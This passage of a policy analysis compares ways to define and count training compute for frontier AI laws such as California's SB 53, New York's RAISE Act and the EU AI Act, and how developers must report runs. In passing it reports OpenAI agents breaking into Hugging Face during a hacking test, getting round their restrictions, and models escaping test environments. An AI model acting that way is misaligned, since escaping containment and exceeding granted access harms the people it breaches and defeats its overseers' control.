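At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That threshold concerns the seriousness and setting of the incident, not the 10^26 FLOP line. The law's list of reportable incidents includes deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but leaves out what happens during an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and they physically hurt nobody. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

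Both accounts could be right, since outsiders don't know whether the main model's training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If it didn't, both the compute threshold and the incident rule excluded the break-in from the law. But the incident rule was enough to exclude it, so a lower threshold would not by itself have made OpenAI report it. OpenAI seems to have read the law the same way. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The request did not include a new compute threshold.

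The state's review in November went in a similar direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the review after what the governor's office called dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The review's main recommendations are state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing through all stages of training; wider incident reporting, with emergency shutdown powers; and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. None of these sets a new compute figure, and standards for all AI companies, taken literally, need no size threshold.

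A few weeks later, on 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, strengthen enforcement and place outside evaluators inside companies. Its prospects look fair, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on the review's recommendations, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

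### What a good definition has to do

SB 53 contains its own test for a better definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider three practical qualities:

- whether a developer can tell, before it starts training, that the definition will cover it
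- how simple that is to determine
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

It must also look at thresholds elsewhere, and align with a federal definition where that suits the purposes of the law.

The 10^26 line does very well on the first two, since a developer can work out the total from its plans. It does worse on the third than its defenders hoped. Nesov had estimated that the original Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut the estimate severalfold after McCandlish's announcement. Nesov, a careful outsider with years of practice, had probably put some of the world's best-known models on the wrong side of the line, and learned of it only because the developer volunteered the information. Outsiders could verify the number in principle, as Heim and Koessler wrote, but they would need access to the developer's records or chips.

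### Lowering the line to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would keep the rule simple and probably cover most of the models that McCandlish described. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the change will reach startups. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of the chip time in the standard example, or about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Renting them would cost roughly $14 million, and many startups have raised more than that. But Anthropic's version applies only to large developers, so a startup would have to become much larger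 before it faced the duties. Sacks's objection is stronger against a bill that lowered the threshold for all developers.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also make the authority's job harder, a problem that gets less attention, because it would have to look for runs a tenth of the size. Colossus 2 could in theory finish one in under five hours, and ten racks of Vera Rubin chips could do it in 100 days. It is easy to ask honest developers to declare such runs but much harder to find one that a developer has hidden, and this is what worries backslashN about Anthropic's announcement. Some proposals for an international slowdown depend on the assumption that everybody who could train a dangerous model needs a cluster big enough to monitor. AI Futures Project's "Plan A", for example, would make algorithmic improvements public on that assumption. If frontier models need less compute than the planners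 thought, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

### Testing the company instead of the run

Several bills also test the developer's size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill in 2025 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. According to a later analysis by the committee, the bill's author raised the figure to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

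Revenue is a simple measure, known in advance and, for most companies, on file with an auditor or a tax office. But a company can have little revenue when it trains a leading model. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A similar company could train a leading model and stay exempt from the heaviest duties until its revenue grew. A revenue threshold alone would also cover supermarkets and banks, so it only makes sense alongside some test of what the company does.

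Spending on AI research is a closer measure of the activity that matters. Two bills use a spending test: Representative Lori Trahan's federal FRONTIER Act and California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced alongside AB 1. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that SB 27's limits apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the last 12 months, including compute and staff, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP.

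The spending figure in that pair determines almost entirely which developers are covered. At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million hours on an H100, enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A developer spending that much could reach 10^25 FLOP with less than 2% of its budget, so hardly any would meet the spending test but not the compute test. The advantage is that a company can no longer avoid coverage by training more efficiently. Anthropic could halve the compute in every model it trains and still be covered because of its spending.

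A spending test also has gaps. It depends on what a company books as "frontier AI research", which accountants have some freedom to decide, particularly in a conglomerate that uses the same engineers and chips for advertising or search. Listed companies publish audited totals, but the public knows little about the budgets of private or state-backed laboratories. The test also misses a small team that copies published methods or starts from somebody else's model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in ETO AGORA's database, acknowledges this last gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

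### A line that moves

If the problem with 10^26 FLOP is its age, the law could let someone update it. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, would have let California's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation, with the original definition staying in force if the agency did nothing. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the legislature removed it. The department can now only recommend a change, which the legislature has to pass. The first recommendations are due fifteen months after Newsom signed the bill. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it will fall by almost three-quarters in that time.

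Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, which supporters of a moving threshold don't always make clear. If the aim is to watch a small group of leaders, the threshold should rise as runs grow. Kumar and Manning tried this in their forecast by counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and got a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If the aim is to catch every model that could, say, help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. The two aims conflict badly in 2026. If Anthropic's next run reaches 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the record would be 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the compute used for most of the Claude models McCandlish described.

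A rising threshold also does badly on California's criteria. A developer can't know whether its run is within a factor of ten of the largest one unless it knows how much compute that run used, and rivals keep their totals secret. A run that the definition covered at the start might later fall outside it because a competitor had finished a larger one. A published figure that an agency revises every six months would avoid this, but it would give the agency more discretion than California's legislature was willing to grant in 2025.

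### Testing for capabilities

The most direct trigger would be what a model can do. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative proposed in January 2026, combined a capability requirement with several measures of size. These included company valuation, research spending, staff numbers and a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which a commission could change.

A threshold based on capabilities would cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and exempt a harmless one trained with more. But it would be triggered too late to give an authority notice of a run, because developers discover some abilities only partway through training, as OpenAI did with Astra. Outsiders would also need access to the model to verify the test results, and a developer that wants to avoid coverage has little reason to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Capability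 tests are better suited to deciding what happens once an authority knows about a run.

Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, because it measures the model and a developer can predict it from smaller runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, for instance, the stage in which OpenAI's agents first got round their restrictions. An outsider would also need the model and an agreed set of test documents to check the figure.

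| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Can the developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | The largest runs | Efficient frontier models | Yes | Roughly, without access to records |
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Most models from the leading companies | Startups; later, more efficient models | Yes | Same difficulty, with smaller runs to find |
| Revenue above $500 million | Established sellers | Well-funded laboratories without products | Yes | Usually |
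| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Efficient developers as well as wasteful ones | Small teams; creative accounting | Mostly | Well for listed companies |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | A steady number of leaders | Dangerous models behind the frontier | No, it depends on rivals | No, while totals are secret |
| Capability tests | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers fail to find | No | Only with access to the model |
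| Pretraining loss | Gains from better methods | Gains from reinforcement learning | Approximately | Only with access to the model |

Compute is hard to replace for learning about runs before they start, because it is the only entry in the table that describes a particular run and that a developer knows exactly beforehand. A better rule would probably use spending to determine which developers have to report, and a low compute threshold to determine which of their runs they report. Large companies could file a short notice for each run above 10^25 FLOP at trivial cost, and test results could then be used to choose which models get more attention. This rule would have covered the Claude models that the 10^26 threshold missed, and it would exempt nearly all startups.

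A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still need regular revision. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A 10^25 threshold adopted in early 2027 would then be as out of date by spring 2029 as a 10^26 threshold would be in early 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois have already modelled frameworks on California's SB 53, so an outdated threshold in California can spread to other states.

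## Counting the computation that belongs to one model

To apply any computation threshold set by law, somebody has to decide which work counts toward a model and choose a way to estimate the total. These choices can determine whether a model near the threshold is counted as above it.

### Six operations per weight per token

The model-based estimate is the rule of thumb used earlier for Falcon and Llama 3:

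operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from what training does with each weight for each token:

1. The model multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum (2 operations). This is the forward pass.
2. Working backwards from the error in the prediction, software calculates how much each input contributed to it, so that earlier layers can be corrected too (2 operations).
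3. The software calculates how the weight itself should change and adds this to the changes suggested by other tokens (2 operations).

Inference involves only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Erben and colleagues point out that if a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, each frozen weight skips the last step of training and takes 4 operations per token.

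The amount of training data matters as much as the model's size in this formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count computation under the EU's AI Act, and an annex includes calculations for several small models. A model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

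The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. A model with 2 trillion weights that uses 500 billion of them for each token does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 500 billion weights, so counting all 2 trillion would overstate the total fourfold.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. The European Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has far more weights than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. Every modern model meets that condition, so the condition is probably a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the annex cites for the formula, instead compare the text length with the width of the model's layers, which is much smaller than the number of weights.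 In a standard design with layers 16,000 numbers wide, comparing tokens takes about as much computation as everything else once the text reaches roughly 190,000 tokens. Training on very long documents can therefore use much more computation than the formula estimates.

### Why the two estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared this formula with the hardware-based method, used earlier for the standard example, on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

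Part of the gap comes from work the chips do that the formula doesn't count. Developers often save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform 8 operations per weight per token instead of 6, a third more. Restarts after a crash also use chip time without improving the final weights.

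The two methods can also agree because the calculation is circular. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model-based formula predicts by the maximum the chips could perform. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives the model-based estimate again.

The European Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and documents its assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used 10^26. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set no margin of error and prescribe no method.

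### What each law includes

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the RAISE Act's original definition of a frontier model with one almost identical to California's. The New York and California laws both count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The EU guidelines start from the wider principle that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then list exceptions.

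| Computation | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned; probably doesn't count | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Not mentioned; probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Failed or discarded experiments | Not mentioned; probably don't count | Don't count if people only learn from them |
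| Mixture-of-experts models | Operations performed, so active weights only | Same |
| Merged models | Unclear | Training of all the merged weights counts |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts like any other | Counts like any other |
| Changes by a second developer | Second developer is covered only if its own computation exceeds 10^26 | Second developer may take on duties above one-third of the original total |

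The California and New York entries for cases that the laws don't mention are readings of the text, which no court has tested.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

President Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which examined that order, the AI Act and the vetoed SB 1047, warned that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then "fine-tune" it on general data until it matched a larger one. SB 53 has since closed this gap by adding together the computation from each stage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

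Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a milder rule that counts fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They took the figure from published scaling data, in which a model's loss varied by about 1% by chance. A reliable improvement would therefore have to be about 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute. They wanted to spare the many people who make small changes to existing models. More than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

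However, loss is a poor guide to what a little extra training can do. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Adding that 2% to the total would rarely take a model over a threshold, so neither rule deals with the problem. Counting everything is still simpler, and it gives developers no reason to stop at 14%.

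For reinforcement learning, the total has to include the computation used to produce attempts as well as to update the weights. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a developer that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the practice moves because they depended on the program's current state and were of little use for training anything else. Under the EU guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train a reward model, the separate model that scores attempts. Running the reward model isn't listed as an exception, so it presumably counts.

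### When another company changes the model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version. The Commission expects this to apply when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If the company doesn't know the original total, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

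The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary limit is 3 × 10^25, but a company that can't find out the total is held to 3.3 × 10^24. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the total, although the developer doesn't have to provide it just to help them.

SB 53 has a larger gap. According to the text in AGORA's database, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10^26 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the weights, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The final model took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but read literally, the law makes neither company a frontier developer. The RAISE Act uses the same wording. The legislature could close the gap by assigning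 responsibility to whoever takes the combined total over the threshold, with a minimum contribution so that small adjustments don't count.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because it may not be able to distinguish that data from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors would get a useful dataset for free.

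Erben and colleagues would exclude all computation used to generate synthetic data, because several models can share a dataset, an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it, and a company that makes its own data would have a higher total than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's approach seems better for private data that a developer generates itself, since the developer has the records and could otherwise move a growing share of its computation out of the total. Computation for bought data is harder to count, because the buyer may not know how much was used.

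Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without repeating the teacher's training. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million. That buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause.

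So neither state still has a special rule for distilled models. A company could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and release a student trained with 2 × 10^25. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, even though that is the model the public uses. In the EU, the computation used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, but the computation used to generate private training data for the student does.

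Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover any distilled model (a "student") whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for all distilled models. The tenfold figure has weak support because it comes largely from comparing the sizes of students and teachers, and a smaller student may be less capable. Their chart of equally capable models shows a 60% saving in computation, or a factor of 2.5. Covering students of covered teachers is simpler, and New York's $5 million minimum would have exempted small models made for phones. But a company that distils another company's model may not know whether the teacher is above the threshold, just as outsiders misjudged Anthropic's models.

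### Experiments, merged models and low precision

The EU guidelines exclude computation used for research whose only contribution is what people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned branches of a run. This is sensible, because otherwise all of a laboratory's research computation could count towards its next model. The annex doesn't settle whether the unused versions count when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. They resemble discarded samples of synthetic data, which count, but they also resemble failed experiments, which don't.

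Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 2.5 × 10^25 each, and merges them. Each version totals 8.5 × 10^25, but the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^26 if the developer counts the base once and adds both specialisations, as the EU guidelines and Erben and colleagues recommend. Under SB 53, merging is probably a "material modification", but the law refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular and doesn't specify how to treat two.

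Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts. They would count only the largest component, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They admit that developers could use this to hide computation. The EU guidelines avoid this problem by counting the computation that went into any existing weights a developer builds in.

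Low-precision arithmetic is easier to count, because an 8-bit multiplication is one operation, just like a 16-bit one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also include integer operations, so a developer can't get under the threshold by changing the number format. Counting all precisions equally makes sense because, according to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions.

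The same study suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, because its arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. This exception is doubtful because an addition is still an operation, however little energy it uses. With that factor, a run that would otherwise total 10^26 FLOP would count as about 2.7 × 10^24.

### A model near the threshold

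Take a model with 500 billion active weights and 24 trillion training tokens. Pre-training uses

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Producing each token takes 2 operations per weight and learning from it takes 6, so this is enough for about 5 trillion tokens of attempts. Generating private synthetic data adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model of the same size to write 15 trillion tokens, most of which the developer might discard.

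| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 8.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| All three | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

Under the likely reading of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the total is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is not a frontier model. Under the EU's counting rules, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference doesn't affect the model's status in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and pre-training alone used about seven times that. But if California adopted the EU's counting rules and kept its own threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the model would count as a frontier model there.

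Smaller details can also change the answer. If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the EU total falls to 9.2 × 10^25. If it recomputes all the intermediate results during pre-training, and California decides that this counts, pre-training rises to 9.6 × 10^25 and reinforcement learning takes the model over the threshold even before synthetic data is counted. The 30% margin is wider than any of these differences. A reported total of 1.07 × 10^26 is consistent with anything from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.39 × 10^26.

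Now suppose a second company did the reinforcement learning, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than one-third of the original 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^25, so the EU rule would not make the company responsible for the new version. If the company didn't know the original total, it would be responsible, because its computation would be six times the fallback limit.

### Closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the threshold for other techniques that save compute, such as model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model as the starting point for a larger one. They estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 FLOP for American models made this way. Lower thresholds for particular techniques are hard to justify when better data and algorithms save as much compute or more and get no adjustment.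 Developers would also dispute which technique they had used. Lowering the threshold for everyone accounts for all the savings at once.

Counting rules probably can't fully account for inference, the computation a model uses to answer requests. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, giving a model 100 to 1,000 times more computation for each answer can make up for about 100 times less in training. They would add the equivalent amount of training computation to the training total, but the developer often can't know before training how much computation customers will use. The conversion is also easy to get wrong. In their illustration, they treat a rise in computation per request from 10^11 to 10^15 as a factor of 1,000, when it is 10,000.

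Exemptions for minor work also need care. Erben and colleagues would let developers omit techniques from their detailed accounts if those techniques together use less than 20% of the total computation, unless the authority asks for them. In the example above, reinforcement learning is 19% of the full total, so leaving it out would put the model below the threshold.

A better rule for California and New York would name synthetic data and distillation, say whether recomputation counts, and require a notice whenever the best estimate comes within 30% of the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that means any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25. The model in the example would then need a notice under either state's likely reading, even if the last few per cent of its estimate were still unsettled.

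New York can make some of these changes sooner than California, where the legislature would have to pass them. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law, so the office could probably issue counting instructions without another vote. The office is less likely to be able to restore the distillation clause, since the legislature deliberately took it out.

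## What developers must report, and when

A reporting rule for models above a compute threshold sets out who must report, when and how often, what the report must contain, who may read it, and the penalty for failing to report. Timing matters most for an authority that wants to act before a model exists. Among the laws compared here, only the European Union's AI Act currently requires developers to report a large model before or during its training. California's SB 53 and the American laws modelled on it mostly require documents at release and reports after serious incidents.

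### A rule that looked six months ahead

The most detailed American attempt to get early notice was a proposed rule that never took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training or planning to train models above the threshold, and from anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed the permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

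The proposal had two steps. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, including physical security and cybersecurity
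- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities
- anything else that bore on safety or national security

If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it. A company that had filed once and then had nothing to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

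Reporting in two steps suits training runs well because the first email takes minutes to write and contains little worth stealing, and BIS could then fit its questions to the run. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

The reporting schedule was a weaker part of the design. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, when a 100-day run would be three-quarters finished and a 20-day run would be long over. The delay mattered less in 2024, when the largest sites needed about a month to perform 10^26 FLOP and companies had to arrange the chips well in advance. A company with a site like Colossus 2 can now begin such a run at short notice.

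The proposal also didn't make clear whether stages of training counted together. It applied the threshold to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A company could have argued that 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning were two runs, both below the threshold. BIS would probably have disagreed, but SB 53 avoids the argument by adding the stages together.

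The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 29,000 H100s in the standard example are less than a third of that, so their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists as a proposal that the department never finalised. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the revoking order's full effect alongside the administration's later policy.

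The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study the country's industrial base. A later president could probably revive the rule without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. A company might challenge the rule in court, because the Act concerns supplies for national defence. BIS devoted much of its explanation to arguing that the military will need AI models and therefore needs to know whether they are safe.

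### Who has to report

The reporting duty in the Commerce proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents, firms organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would have applied to American developers even if they trained models abroad, but not to foreign developers training abroad.

The EU's reporting duty applies to developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, wherever they train those models. It probably doesn't cover every model that a company keeps for its own use. For example, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not cover the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

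In California, a company counts as a "frontier developer" when it begins a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but the law's text in ETO AGORA's database doesn't require it to report the run to anyone. Its main duties begin when it releases the model, and the heavier ones apply only to large developers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines "large" differently. A large frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the bill's main duties would still not apply to well-funded laboratories without products.

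If only developers have to report, the authority hears only from those who choose to comply. Cluster owners and cloud companies can report too, and the authority can compare their reports with the developers'.

### The moment of notice

A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 120 days on the standard cluster, which performs about 10^24 FLOP a day. A rule that requires developers to report planned runs could give an authority months of warning, while a rule triggered by the start of training gives it 120 days at most. If notice is due when the total passes 10^26 FLOP, it comes around day 100, when five-sixths of the work is done. A rule triggered by release gives no notice until the model is finished, and none if the company never releases it.

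Later notices are more accurate, but a company can easily correct an early one. The best arrangement is probably an early notice with a duty to update it.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to this. A developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP or it "becomes known" that the model will. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its beginning, developers have to allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether their model will pass the threshold. For a large run, the two weeks should therefore start when the company commits to the training plan.

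The phrase "becomes known" will be hard to enforce in marginal cases. A developer could plan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, extend the run halfway through, and say it learned only then that the model would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Chip bookings and internal budgets would usually show whether this was true, if the Commission asked for them. The excuse would not be credible for a model intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP, because the developer planned from the start to use more than ten times the threshold.

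The Act doesn't set a minimum period between notice and training. A company that approves a run on Monday and begins training on Tuesday can lawfully send its notice 13 days after training begins. Requiring notice at least 30 days before training would guarantee some preparation time, but it would also delay companies that already had chips ready.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses accumulated training compute as its trigger. A presidential decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. A company whose system qualifies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore receives an account of the company's risk management, but no notice before a run starts.

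Current federal policy in the United States leaves the timing to the companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this based on the model's hacking abilities, not its training compute. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, though two days would also meet the terms.

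Developers could use early discussions under this order to tell officials about a model while it is still in training, but they are not required to, and the order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is narrow. The public cannot judge how narrow that definition is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in October.

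Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, although the arrangement is voluntary. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 29 September, the White House followed Order 14409 with an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented both as a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

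### What a report contains

California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to include the training compute or the dates and location of training, so an official could not work out, even from all the reports together, how many runs had exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

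The EU's notice has the narrower purpose of showing that the model meets the threshold, so it consists mainly of an estimate of training compute. The developer can also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, would require the most of developers. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have to give the NSA a covered model's weights, and the files and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA could then test the model itself instead of reading about it. It would also hold copies of very valuable files, so its security would have to be at least as good as the developers'. The 21 days may be too short for testing, and the bill doesn't require developers to delay release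 until the tests finish or to fix any problems found.

A notice of a run can be much shorter than any of these, and the developer can report its test results and security arrangements later, when the authority asks, as Commerce intended.

### How often, and how soon after an incident

A fixed calendar is easy for companies to follow and makes a missing report easy to notice. Reports tied to events arrive sooner, but an authority that receives nothing can't tell whether nothing happened or a company failed to report. The Commerce proposal dealt with this by making companies confirm each quarter that they had no runs to report.

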